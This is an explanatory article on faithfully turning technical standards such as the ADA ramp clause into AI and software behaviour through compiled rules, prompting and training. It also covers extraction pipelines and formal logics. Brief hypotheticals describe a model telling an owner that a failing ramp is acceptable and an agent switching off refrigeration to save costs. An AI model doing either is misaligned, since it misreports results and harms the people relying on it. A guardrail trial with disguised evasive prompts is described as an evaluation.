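# Translating technical standards documents into model behavior faithfully

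## Standards documents and three ways to make a model follow them

A technical standard is a published document that states requirements or recommendations for a product, a process or a practice. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes thousands of them, covering everything from screw threads to hospital management. Clinical guidelines and building codes also count as standards in this sense. Experts write these documents for trained readers, such as architects, nurses and auditors, who fill in a lot that the text leaves out.

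Software has applied standards for decades, for example to check drawings against building codes or to propose a patient's next test. For most of that time, a specialist had to rewrite each passage as program code by hand. Large language models now do part of that rewriting, and they can also read a standard and act on it directly. Either way, someone has to check whether the resulting behavior matches what the document requires.

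### Clauses and their force

A clause is the smallest passage of a standard that requires, recommends, permits or defines something, and it usually has its own number. Its verb determines its force, or modality. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, define these verbs in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the drafting rules for their committees. "Shall" marks a requirement, which must be objectively checkable and must be met by anyone claiming conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" marks a permission. A product can therefore conform to a standard even if its makers ignore every "should" in it.

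Other bodies use other conventions, and "must" is the word most likely to mislead. ISO uses it only for constraints from outside the document, such as a statute or a law of nature. OASIS, which publishes standards for data exchange, uses "MUST" in capitals for requirements, but a lower-case "must" in its specifications may express only an aim.

Clinical guidelines grade the force of their recommendations on a different scale. Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which classifies recommendations as strong or conditional. A strong recommendation means the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, and clinicians should follow it for most patients. A conditional one, called "weak" in older guidelines, means the balance is close or uncertain, so well-informed patients would make different choices and the clinician should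 help each one decide. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes a similar distinction, using "offer" for stronger recommendations and "consider" for weaker ones. A program that responds to "consider" by ordering the test is treating the recommendation almost as a "shall". Even a strong recommendation is less binding than ISO's "shall", because a clinician with a good reason may depart from it.

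Current models also review standards worst when the errors involve force or definitions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese national standards and asked 14 language models to find them. The best result was 82 percent of errors found for text outside the document's declared scope, 42 percent for errors in the strength of "shall", "should" and "may", and 26 percent for terms that departed from their definitions. Human reviewers found 83 percent of all errors, while the best single model found 52 percent. A model earned credit only if it named the right section, category and exact type of error, so some of the misses are errors that a model noticed but mislabeled. The study also tested proofreading, and a model that overlooks a weakened "shall" in that task may still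 obey a correct one.

### The ramp clause

The US Department of Justice's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design* (2010) sets minimum requirements under the Americans with Disabilities Act for new and altered buildings. Section 405.2 contains most of the parts of a standard in a few lines. Its basic rule is that "Ramp runs shall have a running slope not steeper than 1:12", which means at least twelve inches of horizontal length for every inch of height. An exception allows steeper ramps at existing sites, buildings and facilities, within the limits of a table, "where such slopes are necessary due to space limitations".

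| Running slope of the ramp | Greatest rise in an existing site |
|---|---|
| Steeper than 1:12, up to 1:10 | 6 inches (150 mm) |
| Steeper than 1:10, up to 1:8 | 3 inches (75 mm) |
| Steeper than 1:8 | Prohibited |

The exception is a permission, although its verb is "shall be permitted". A program that treated every "shall" as a requirement would make the owners of old buildings install steep ramps. An advisory note after the table could also be mistaken for a requirement, because it uses the imperative "provide ramps with the least possible running slope". An imperative in an ISO test method is a requirement, but this one is not, because the regulations that adopt the ADA Standards say that advisory notes and figures are not binding on their own unless specifically stated otherwise.

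Definitions also determine what a rule covers. The document defines a ramp as a walking surface with a running slope steeper than 1:20, so section 405.2 does not apply to a path at 1:21. It defines "runningslope" as well, but not "existing" or "space limitations". For undefined words, it refers readers to "collegiate dictionaries", in the sense that the context implies. The drafters defined a similar term, "technically infeasible", which covers alterations that would require removing a load-bearing member or that other site constraints prevent. They did not use that term in the ramp exception, so a programmer who applied its definition there would be writing a new rule.

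The meaning of 405.2 also depends on other sections, so a program that holds only the text of 405.2 lacks part of the rule. Section 405.1 limits the ramp rules to ramps on accessible routes and exempts some aisle ramps in assembly areas, while 406.1 extends the slope limit to curb ramps. Section 104.1.1 allows "conventional industry tolerances" on most dimensions, without giving their size, and its advisory note excludes design work. A finished ramp slightly steeper than 1:12 may therefore comply where a drawing of the same ramp would not. Section 103 accepts any alternative design that gives substantially equivalent or greater access.

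Copies and summaries of a standard introduce their own changes. Corada's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design Pocket Guide* prints the ban on slopes steeper than 1:8 as a footnote to the table. The Department's web page puts the same sentence inside a column heading, where a program that reads only the rows would miss it. The U.S. Access Board's *Ramps and Curb Ramps*, an official guide to the requirements, lists the steeper slopes under "Alterations" and gives the condition as "where space is limited", which omits the word "necessary". A cramped site where a 1:12 ramp would just fit meets the guide's condition but not the standard's, so a developer who works from the guide because it is easier to read starts with a different rule.

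### Compiling, prompting and training

Compiling means turning the clause into a formalization, a version in logic or code that a program can execute. Leaving the cross-references aside, a compiled 405.2 would pass a ramp if

- its slope is at most 1/12; or
- the site already exists, *and* lack of space makes a steeper slope necessary, *and* either the slope is at most 1/10 with a rise of at most 6 inches, or the slope is at most 1/8 with a rise of at most 3 inches.

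Anyone can compare these lines with the clause, and the program gives the same answer to the same input every time. Deadlines and exceptions nested inside exceptions need more careful logic than this. Most of the work is in writing the rules. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, point out that platforms for running such rules, including OpenFisca, which governments use for tax and benefit law, can be used only after experts have converted the text. In their own system, a language model drafts the rules, and a model also judges whether each rule can be given an objective pass or fail. It judged that 86 percent of the rules from the US health privacy regulation could, but only a third of those from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act. For the remaining rules, somebody has to decide what, if anything, a program could check.

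Prompting skips the formalization, so nobody has to write rules. The developer puts the text of the standard into the model's prompt, the input it reads before answering, along with the drawing or the patient record. When a new edition comes out, the developer only has to replace the file. The drawback is that the model interprets the standard, finds the facts and reaches the verdict internally, and a reviewer sees only the answer and whatever explanation comes with it. Datla and colleagues add that these systems still depend on careful hand-written prompts to reflect the actual clauses.

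Training changes the model so that it behaves as the document requires without having the text in its prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward the model for the kinds of answers people prefer. In Constitutional AI, the model criticizes and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and developers train it on the results. Both methods improve a model's general conduct. But according to Datla and colleagues, they are weak for standards because every policy change requires new data and another round of training, and nobody has a straightforward way to verify compliance with each separate obligation.

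Changes between editions illustrate the first weakness. A US state or local government that began construction on or after September 15, 2010 and before March 15, 2012 could follow the 2010 Standards, the 1991 Standards or an older federal document, the Uniform Federal Accessibility Standards. For construction that began later, only the 2010 Standards applied. A compiled rule can check the start date, and a prompt can include the right edition. A trained model may have absorbed all three documents, along with reprints and summaries, without any way to distinguish them.

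Developers can combine the routes. For example, they can put a standard in the prompt of a model with general training and also use a guardrail, which runs beside the model and blocks outputs that break compiled rules.

### Faithfulness, and three places to lose it

A formalization or model is faithful to a standard in case c if what it does, B(c), matches what the standard requires, S(c). Over a range of cases, it is faithful to the extent that B(c) = S(c) across them. Because this definition compares outcomes, it applies equally to code, a prompted model and a trained model. It assumes that S(c) has a settled value, but open-textured words such as "necessary" do not always determine one. Choosing and scoring the cases is a separate problem.

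Suppose the owner of an old library is altering a side entrance whose door is five inches above the pavement, and proposes a ramp 50 inches long, a slope of 1:10. The table allows that slope for a rise of up to six inches, so the verdict depends on whether the steeper slope is necessary. After the architect sets aside room for the landings, 72 inches remain for the ramp. A 1:12 ramp needs only 60, so the steeper slope is not necessary and the correct verdict is that the proposed ramp fails.

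A system would wrongly pass the ramp if its formalization included the table and the condition that the site already exists, but omitted the closing words about necessity. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model Using Large Language Models*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had a model translate cancer guidelines into logical rules and asked clinicians to review them. Omissions of this sort were the most common error. The rules were mostly plausible but missing a qualifier, such as the word "urgent" or the name of the disease to be monitored. It would be harder to notice that a formalization had left out the whole exception for ramps. It would reject every ramp steeper than 1:12, so it would reach the right verdict on the library for the wrong reason, and would err only at some other old building with just 50 inches of space for a ramp. One correct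 answer is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, and a set of test cases in which the exception never applies is not much better.

A program can encode a rule correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if it has the wrong facts. Suppose it takes its measurements from an old site plan, which shows a garden wall that the library has since demolished. The plan leaves only 50 inches free, so the program wrongly concludes that a 1:12 ramp does not fit. In the clinical study, Gupta and colleagues tested their pancreatic cancer rules on 20 written patient histories, and the system produced 77 percent of the recommendations that the clinicians' reading of the guideline called for. The researchers attributed most of the errors to patient facts that the model had missed or added when it read the histories. The sample was small and triggered only about 64 percent of the rules, so the test could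 not reveal faults in the others.

Missing facts can cause errors because the solver in that study, a program that works out which conclusions follow from a set of rules, treats any fact that nobody has stated as false. For a patient, this turns "not tested" into "does not have it". For the ramp, the effect depends on how the programmer phrased the condition. When nobody has measured the space, a rule that permits a steep ramp if "space is too short for 1:12" makes the solver reject the ramp, while a rule that permits one unless "a 1:12 ramp fits" makes the solver accept it. The two phrasings mean the same thing to a human reader and give identical results on a fully measured site.

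The last step is from rule to action, and it can go wrong even when the formalization and measurements are right and the program correctly returns "fails". The design software may file that result as a warning among forty others and release the drawings to the contractor, who builds the ramp at 1:10. Or a language model, asked for an encouraging tone, may write to the owner that the ramp is acceptable with minor reservations. Permissions can also be misapplied. At a building where 50 inches really is the limit, the program correctly reports that a 1:10 ramp is permitted, but a design agent that treats "permitted" as "specified" then draws 1:10 ramps at all the other doors.

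With compiled rules, an engineer can usually find out which step failed. If the logged verdict was right, the fault lies in what happened afterwards. If it was wrong, the engineer can rerun the program on measurements checked by hand. The rule is at fault if the verdict is still wrong, and the facts were at fault if it is now right. A prompted or trained model can fail in the same three ways, by recognizing the violation and approving the ramp anyway, misreading the clause, or misreading the drawing. The engineer can ask the model to list the facts and the rule it applied, but these may not be the ones that produced its answer.

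## Extracting obligations from prose

Compiling a standard starts with what researchers call obligation extraction, which means finding the passages that require something and working out who has to do what, when, and with what exceptions. Analysts used to do this by hand, and later wrote programs that searched for typical sentence patterns. According to *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), a review of that work, duties are often embedded in conditions and exceptions that such patterns miss. Newer systems use a language model to read the text and ordinary code for the record-keeping.

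Datla and colleagues describe one of these systems, Policy-to-Tests, step by step. It turns a policy document into JSON records (text with labeled fields) that guardrails and testing software can use.

### Finding the clauses

The pipeline first removes boilerplate and cuts the document into passages. Each passage keeps its section heading and an identifier, so a reviewer can trace any rule to its source. Datla and colleagues tried three sizes of passage and found that whole paragraphs worked best. Single sentences produced few duplicate rules, but the rules were incomplete because the qualifiers were often in a neighboring sentence. Overlapping windows of several sentences kept the qualifiers, but the model tended to restate the same rule from each window.

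Splitting by paragraph would still break up the ramp clause, because the rule, the exception and the table in section 405.2 are separate blocks on the Access Board's *About the ADA Accessibility Standards* page. A model given only the opening paragraph would record an absolute limit. A model given only the table would have no indication that the rows apply to existing sites that are short of space. For a document with this layout, splitting by numbered section is safer.

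An optional filter then picks out sentences that are likely to impose duties. It looks for modal verbs, exception cues, actors, numbers, deadlines and cross-references, and gives less weight to definitions. This reduces the number of calls to the language model, but Datla and colleagues warn that it can miss duties that lack an explicit cue or run over several bullets. A filter that searched only for "shall" and "must" would make both kinds of error on the ADA Standards. It would miss the sentence in section 405.4 that bans most changes in level on ramps, which says they "are not permitted", and it would keep the non-binding advisory note to section 307.2, which contains "must".

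Alternatively, a language model can do the filtering. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) first prompts a model to extract every passage that prescribes, forbids, recommends or permits an action, with the aim of missing as little as possible. Although this takes more processing, it reduces the risk of losing a clause that later steps can't recover, and those steps can still discard false alarms.

### The record for the ramp clause

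Next, a language model splits each passage into atomic rules, with one requirement each, and writes every rule into the same fixed fields. The prompt includes a few worked examples. A careful person using the fields that Datla and colleagues describe might fill in section 405.2 like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | 2010 ADA Standards, section 405.2, passage identifier |
| Actor | The public body or business that builds or alters the facility |
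| Context | Ramps on accessible routes |
| Hazard | Wheelchair users cannot use the ramp safely |
| Conditions | The surface is steeper than 1:20 |
| Requirement | The running slope is not steeper than 1:12 |
| Exceptions | At an existing site, where space limitations make it necessary: up to 1:10 with a rise of at most 6 inches, or up to 1:8 with a rise of at most 3 inches |
| Evidence | Empty |
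| Severity | High |
| Testable | Yes |

Only the requirement and the exceptions come from 405.2. The context comes from 405.1, and the condition comes from the definition of a ramp. "Ramp runs shall have" doesn't state who is responsible, but the actor field is mandatory, so the model has to find the responsible party in the surrounding regulations or guess. The hazard and the severity are the annotator's judgment.

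"Testable" is also a problem because it allows only one yes or no for the whole rule. An inspector can measure a slope of 1:12 but must judge whether a steeper one is "necessary". Answering "yes" hides the part that needs judgment, and answering "no" excludes the measurable limit from the automatic checks.

The evidence field stays empty because the pipeline fills it only when the clause names a document or other artifact. This restriction is sensible because models readily invent evidence. In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked models to write workplace rules that an auditor could enforce from a given set of records. With a plain prompt, the models wrote fluent rules that relied on tracking systems or staff testimony that the records did not contain. Their task was to write new rules, but a model given an empty evidence field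 may invent evidence in much the same way.

The record has no field for modality. If the model splits the ramp exception into a separate rule, the permission to build a steeper ramp ends up under "requirement". The printed schema also leaves out the fields for conditions and exceptions, and it forbids extra fields, so it would reject the record above. The paper reports scores for both fields, so the experiments presumably used a fuller version.

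*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments on proposed US regulations, uses an extraction prompt better suited to this purpose. Each record has fields for the modal verb, the type (obligation, permission, prohibition, condition or exception) and the number of its parent record. The ramp clause would become an obligation, with a permission attached to it and a prohibition on slopes steeper than 1:8 attached to the permission.

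### Judging, repairing and merging

A second call to a language model checks each record for an empty scope, a missing hazard, evidence that nobody could verify, and exceptions that conflict with the requirement. If it finds a fault, another call makes the smallest edit that fixes it. An optional check then rewords the source clause slightly and extracts it again, to see whether the rule flips from "must" to "must not". Another optional check passes the rules to a solver, which looks for pairs in which one rule requires what the other forbids.

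*Beyond Similarity* adds a check, written in ordinary code, that every rule has a source passage and every normative passage has a rule. This catches whole clauses that were invented or omitted. It cannot catch a missing qualifier, because the rule and its passage are both present.

The pipeline then merges duplicates, including rules that differ in wording but have similar meanings. This can combine rules that impose different duties, as in the paper's own example. From Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, the model extracted a rule that providers must verify and document that other data would not suffice for detecting bias. It also extracted a rule that their records of processing activities must state why they needed sensitive personal data and why alternatives would not work. Datla and colleagues treat these as one obligation, but a provider who did the analysis and recorded it only in an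 internal memo would satisfy the first rule and break the second.

The last steps mark which rules are testable and write sample prompts for those that a program can check from an AI system's inputs and outputs. The model judged 75 percent of the rules from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard testable, and 44 percent of those from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Processing these two documents, HIPAA and the AI Act cost about $20 in total and took between half an hour and three hours per document. Experienced annotators need five to eight minutes per rule, or 32 to 51 hours for all four documents.

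### How closely the rules match human ones

Datla and colleagues compared the output with an answer key. Two annotators independently extracted the rules from each sampled passage, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

| Document | Passages in the key | Coverage | Span F1 | Field similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 33 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
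| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 43 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 71 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Coverage is the share of passages in the key for which the pipeline produced at least one rule. Span F1, which also accounts for false alarms, equals 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of the pipeline's passages that are in the key and R (recall) is the share of the key's passages that the pipeline found. Both measures show only whether the pipeline found the right passages, so a completely wrong rule still counts as a success if its passage is in the key.

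Field similarity measures content by comparing the pipeline's entries for each passage with the human ones. The actor, data domain and context fields get the full score if the two lists share at least one item, and a language model scores the other fields from 0 to 1. Average field similarity was between 0.24 and 0.30.

According to the paper's abstract, the rules closely match strong human baselines at the level of both passages and rules. That is defensible for passages, except in the AI Act, where the pipeline missed nearly half, but a similarity score below 0.3 does not support it for the content of the rules. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since the average may count missed passages as zero, but dividing by coverage raises the scores only to between 0.34 and 0.44. People also disagree about some fields. Annotator agreement, measured by kappa and alpha (0 is chance and 1 is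 perfect), was 0.83 for which passages contain rules but only about 0.63 for the actor and the hazard. The paper lacks the same similarity score between two human annotators, which would show how much room for improvement there is.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The four rows of its corpus table total 225 candidate passages, 475 extracted rules and 385 unique rules, but the printed totals are 276, 522 and 427. The missing 42 unique rules match a fifth, unnamed source in the annotation statistics. In those statistics, the human key also has exactly as many rules per document as the pipeline's final output. Independent readers are unlikely to get the same counts, so either the annotators worked from the pipeline's rules or the paper contains one set of counts twice. If recall is 0.55, F1 cannot exceed 0.71 even with perfect precision, which is hard to reconcile with the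 F1 of 0.79 for the AI Act.

The benefit of judging and repairing depended on the model. With GPT-5-mini, coverage rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.94, and the similarity of the requirement field rose from 0.54 to 0.56. With the older GPT-4o-mini, span F1 improved, but coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.80 and requirement similarity from 0.40 to 0.27. Datla and colleagues write that coverage improved for both models, but their table shows that it fell for GPT-4o-mini. The discrepancy matters because they rely on these gains as evidence that the judge works, and nobody graded its verdicts separately. Both models are small and old by late 2026, so a stronger one might well do better.

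### A trained extractor for one family of standards

In *Parsing Construction Standards into Machine-Processable Format*, Ammar and Emara (2026) fine-tuned T5, a much smaller and older language model, on 1,007 human-annotated sentences from parts 2, 3 and 4 of DIN 4108, the German standard on thermal insulation in buildings. The extracted rules feed a program that checks digital building models. F1 was 92.9 percent on test data and 88.0 percent on regulations not used in training.

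These figures can't be compared directly with the much weaker ones for Policy-to-Tests, because they measure how well the model extracts structured information from a sentence, while span F1 measures only how well a model chooses passages. The texts also differ, because insulation rules contain many thresholds and materials and few phrases like "appropriate measures". Working with single sentences makes the task easier too. *CODE-ACCORD* (2024), a corpus of building regulations for training such extractors, includes only self-contained sentences, so a model could score very well on it and still fail on section 405.2, which needs its table.

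The drop of about five points on unseen regulations is modest, and a trained extractor may be the better choice for an organization that checks thousands of drawings against one family of standards. But training it requires annotated sentences, and annotating 1,007 of them would take 84 to 134 hours at five to eight minutes each, the rate that Datla and colleagues give for rules.

### A guardrail built from three rules

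Datla and colleagues also tested whether extracted rules change what an assistant does. They turned three HIPAA rules into a guardrail on its output: use health information only as the regulation permits, do not use genetic information for insurance underwriting, and disclose payment for marketing. They sent 60 prompts to the assistant with and without the guardrail, and a language model judged the answers. The violation rate fell from 34 to 5 percent. Ordinary requests rarely caused violations even without the guardrail (2 percent). The gains came from requests in disguised wording, where the rate fell from 58 to 8 percent, and requests that combined several elements, where it fell from 42 to 6 percent.

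So a few extracted rules can block most violations of those rules, even when users try to get around them. The trial didn't test whether the assistant complied with HIPAA itself, because the judge compared each answer with the JSON rule, not the regulation. If extraction had dropped a qualifier, both the guardrail and the judge would have used the faulty rule. The trial also counted only violations, so a guardrail that blocked too many legitimate answers would have scored just as well. These rules were also among the easier ones to enforce. A program could check 31 of the 77 HIPAA rules from inputs and outputs, but none of the 51 from the AI Act.

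### Recurring errors

Datla and colleagues list the mistakes that survived all their checks. Softened or missing qualifiers are among the most common, as they were in the NICE cancer guidelines. A missing qualifier can make a rule too lenient, as when the ramp exception loses "necessary", or too strict, as when the basic rule loses "on accessible routes". A reviewer who looks only for loopholes will miss the second kind of error.

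Rules also get the wrong scope when the words that set it are in another section. People find linking the two difficult as well. Annotators for *ComplianceNLP* (2026), a system that compares regulations with company policies, agreed less about cross-references (kappa 0.78) than about anything else they marked, mostly because some references were only implied.

Definitions cause a similar problem. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked models multiple-choice questions about terms that a document defines in its own way. One contract used "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an exhibit, and a model that saw the reporting clause without the definition gave the wrong answer about a similar name that was not listed. When software retrieved relevant passages from contracts, only 29 to 44 percent of the retrieved sets included the definition. Asking again helped little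 in a test with invented vocabularies, where DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated 41 percent of its wrong answers in all ten further attempts and its stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Supplying the definition corrected most errors in that test, but only about half in real contracts. A pipeline should therefore attach definitions to every clause that uses the defined term instead of discarding them as boilerplate.

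Having a model read the whole document first also helps. Wang and colleagues built a team of specialized agents to find errors in Chinese standards, which raised the share of errors GPT-5.5 found from 51 to 73 percent. When they removed the agent that read the full document, the share fell to about 42 percent, lower than with a single prompt.

Blurring modality is harder to excuse, because the text usually makes clear whether a sentence is an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or a recommendation. The *ComplianceNLP* annotators agreed more about this than about anything else (kappa 0.89). Policy-to-Tests loses the distinction between "may", "should" and "shall" when it forces clauses into its fields. It stored 117 rules from the voluntary NIST framework under "requirement", along with the legal duties from HIPAA. An extraction can get both the modality and the actor wrong. *Who Gets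 Heeded?* (2026), a study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency responds to public comments, extracted obligations from 36 of the agency's rulemakings. In a validation check, all three extractions that reviewers rated bad came from sentences beginning "EPA may publish", which give the agency a choice. The pipeline had recorded them as duties of the companies the agency regulates.

The list also includes unclear language about time or conditions, scopes that overlap or cover several parties, conditions implied outside the extracted passage, and nested exceptions and negations. The ADA rules contain an example of nesting. The regulations that adopt the ADA Standards require shelters and group homes with more than 50 beds and shared bathing facilities to have a roll-in shower with a seat, and add that certain exceptions in sections 608.3 and 608.4 of the Standards do not apply there.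 An extractor that processed section 608 alone would record those exceptions correctly but mistakenly apply them to a large shelter. A flat list of exceptions cannot represent an exception to an exception. Parent numbers like those in *DOCKET* can at least record which statement modifies which, but the program that runs the rules still has to determine which one prevails.

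## Writing exceptions, permissions and deadlines in logic

Before a program can apply the extracted rules and exceptions, someone has to write them in a formal language that settles how they interact. Ordinary if-then statements fit poorly because a standard usually gives the general case first and modifies it later, sometimes many pages later. The language also has to distinguish obligations from permissions, represent what people must do after breaking a rule, and count days as the document specifies. Most formal languages handle only some of this, so the programmer has to simplify the rest or leave it out.

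### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In July and August 1983, a student named Fariba Sadri translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without help from a lawyer. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result, about 500 rules in Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "A if B and C". To establish A, the system tries to establish B and C from other rules, stored facts or the user's answers. Under one rule, a person is a citizen if they were born in the UK after the Act took effect and had a parent who was a citizen at the time.

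The first version of that rule concluded only that someone was a citizen. The team then found that section 1(3) depended on which earlier subsection had made the person a citizen, so they added the section and the date to the conclusion. Later sections required many similar revisions. Once the program had hundreds of rules, luck largely determined whether a change was easy.

The team handled exceptions with negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to establish Q fails. Section 11(1) gives citizenship to certain people, and section 11(2) withholds it from some of them unless a further condition applies. The program has a separate rule for who is "prevented by 11.2", and its rule for 11(1) requires that the person is not prevented. If the program cannot establish that the exception applies, it applies the general rule. This works well when the records are complete,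 but in the cancer guideline study the same convention turned "not tested" into "does not have it".

Negation as failure gives the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that uses negation as failure throughout cannot establish that either parent qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It treats this as the contrary having been shown and denies the baby citizenship, the opposite of the Act's purpose. Sergot and colleagues fixed this by requiring positive evidence, such as a birth abroad, and by having the program ask about the parents' status only after someone had identified both.

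Prohibitions need different treatment again. Section 40(5) forbids the Secretary of State to deprive people of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, points out that if a programmer writes this as an ordinary rule, the program infers from any deprivation that the Secretary was satisfied, and so treats every deprivation as justified. Kowalski instead proposes an integrity constraint, which specifies a combination of facts that must never occur together. The program then reports a violation when it finds a deprivation without the required judgment. Similarly, if the 1:12 limit for ramps were written as an ordinary rule, a program could infer a compliant slope for any ramp that nobody had measured.

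### Rules that other rules can defeat

In the Prolog version, the general rule has to mention its exceptions. In defeasible logic, a programmer can add exceptions separately without changing the general rule. *Representation results for defeasible logic* defines a theory as a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation, which determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. A strict rule always holds when its conditions do, while a defeasible rule holds unless contrary evidence defeats it. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) explains that a defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

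A defeasible conclusion holds if at least one applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule against it is outranked by some applicable rule for it. An exception to an exception is therefore another rule with a higher rank. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, neither conclusion follows.

The ramp clause needs three rules:

- Defeasible rule: a ramp steeper than 1:12 violates section 405.2.
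- Defeater: this conclusion fails at an existing site where lack of space makes a steeper slope necessary, if the slope is at most 1:10 and the rise at most 150 mm.
- Defeater: it also fails under the same conditions if the slope is at most 1:8 and the rise at most 75 mm.

Defeaters suit this exception because it is a permission. It removes one violation without showing that the ramp is acceptable overall. The cross slope, for example, may still exceed the 1:48 limit in section 405.3. No defeater here removes the violation for a ramp steeper than 1:8. Making that ban a strict rule, however, would leave no room for the alternative designs that section 103 accepts.

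The programmer still has to rank the rules. A phrase such as "subject to subsection (2)" settles the ranking, but many clauses have no such phrase. Basic defeasible logic also has no concept of obligation, so it treats "violates" like any other label, such as "is blue".

### Duties after a breach

Deontic logic adds that concept. In its standard version, O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case, and *p* is permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it. This loses two distinctions that matter in standards. An express permission, such as the ramp exception, is treated the same as a standard's silence on the matter. There is also only one O, so a programmer must either encode a "should" as a "shall" or leave it out.

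The best-known difficulty concerns what people ought to do after breaking a rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described it in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version about a promise to help a friend on Friday. Let *k* mean that you keep the promise and *a* that you apologize on Saturday.

1. You ought to keep the promise: O*k*.
2. It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologize: O(*k* → ¬*a*).
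3. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologize: ¬*k* → O*a*.
4. You do not keep it: ¬*k*.

The four sentences are consistent in English but contradictory in standard deontic logic. Lines 1 and 2 give O¬*a*, an obligation not to apologize, while lines 3 and 4 give O*a*, and the logic does not allow both. Dropping the axiom that forbids this conflict makes things worse, because a single conflict then makes every action both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting line 2 as *k* → O¬*a* avoids the contradiction but makes the line vacuously true. Line 4 makes *k* false, and an if-then statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then".

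Suppose a food standard requires a warehouse to keep a product cold and to destroy any batch that gets warm. A programmer could avoid the paradox by writing "keep it cold or destroy it", but that makes the two options equally acceptable. An agent that minimizes costs might then switch off the refrigeration whenever the product is worth less than the electricity.

One proposed solution, by the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones, separates ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally you keep the promise and do not apologize, but given that you have broken it, you actually ought to apologize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves unclear which obligation should guide action. It suggests that the two are the same kind of obligation, in force at different times. This suits compliance software, which can record the breach and then start the second duty. But timing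 does not help with every case. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats an older example in which a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have a fence and a warning sign if it does have a dog. Once there is a dog, the rules forbid and require the fence at the same time. Wiles's software does not handle this case.

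### Defaults in Catala

Tax and benefit rules mostly calculate amounts, so encoding them often doesn't require an obligation operator. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed for these rules. Its main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a home. A later paragraph raises that cap to $500,000 for some married couples. In Catala, the programmer puts the code for each paragraph of law directly below its text, defining the general cap where the statute does and marking the later definition as an exception.

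Internally, each definition has the form ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩, where the e's are exceptions, j is a condition and c is the general result. The program evaluates the exceptions first.

- If exactly one exception gives a value, that value is the result.
- If two or more do, the program stops with a conflict error.
- If none does and j is true, the result is c.
- If none does and j is false, the result is empty.

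A programmer who forgot to mark the $500,000 cap as an exception would get an error for these couples, because two definitions would apply and neither would take priority. Many ordinary programs would use whichever line ran last, without warning. Catala also exposed an error in the official software for French family benefits.

Catala omits most of deontic logic. It lacks separate types for obligation, permission and prohibition, and Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose an extension that adds them in *Closing the Loop*. A Catala program for the ramp clause can calculate the steepest slope allowed, but it cannot represent the difference between a slope the owner may use and one the owner must use.

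### The ramp clause on numbers

Let E mean that the site already exists and N that space limitations make a slope steeper than 1:12 necessary, and let h be the rise in millimeters. In Catala's internal notation, the steepest slope allowed is

```
⟨ ⟨ | E and N and h ≤ 75 :- 1/8 ⟩,
  ⟨ | E and N and 75 < h ≤ 150 :- 1/10 ⟩
  | true :- 1/12 ⟩
```

Under the full rule, any surface on an accessible route that is steeper than 1:20 must have a slope no greater than this value, unless it is an exempt aisle ramp. The table shows the rule applied to six ramps. Its last column gives the results of a faulty version of the rule, explained below.

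| Site | Slope | Rise | Steeper slope necessary (N) | Steepest allowed | Correct verdict | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 1:9 | 70 mm | Yes | 1:8 | Pass | Pass |
| Existing | 1:9 | 100 mm | Yes | 1:10 | Fail | Fail |
| Existing | 1:10 | 100 mm | Yes | 1:10 | Pass | Pass |
| Existing | 1:9 | 70 mm | No | 1:12 | Fail | Fail |
| New | 1:9 | 70 mm | Yes | 1:12 | Fail | Pass |
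| New | 1:4 | 500 mm | No | 1:12 | Fail | Pass |

In an existing building where space is limited, a 1:9 ramp may rise 70 mm but not 100 mm. To rise 100 mm, the ramp would have to be 1 meter long instead of 900 mm.

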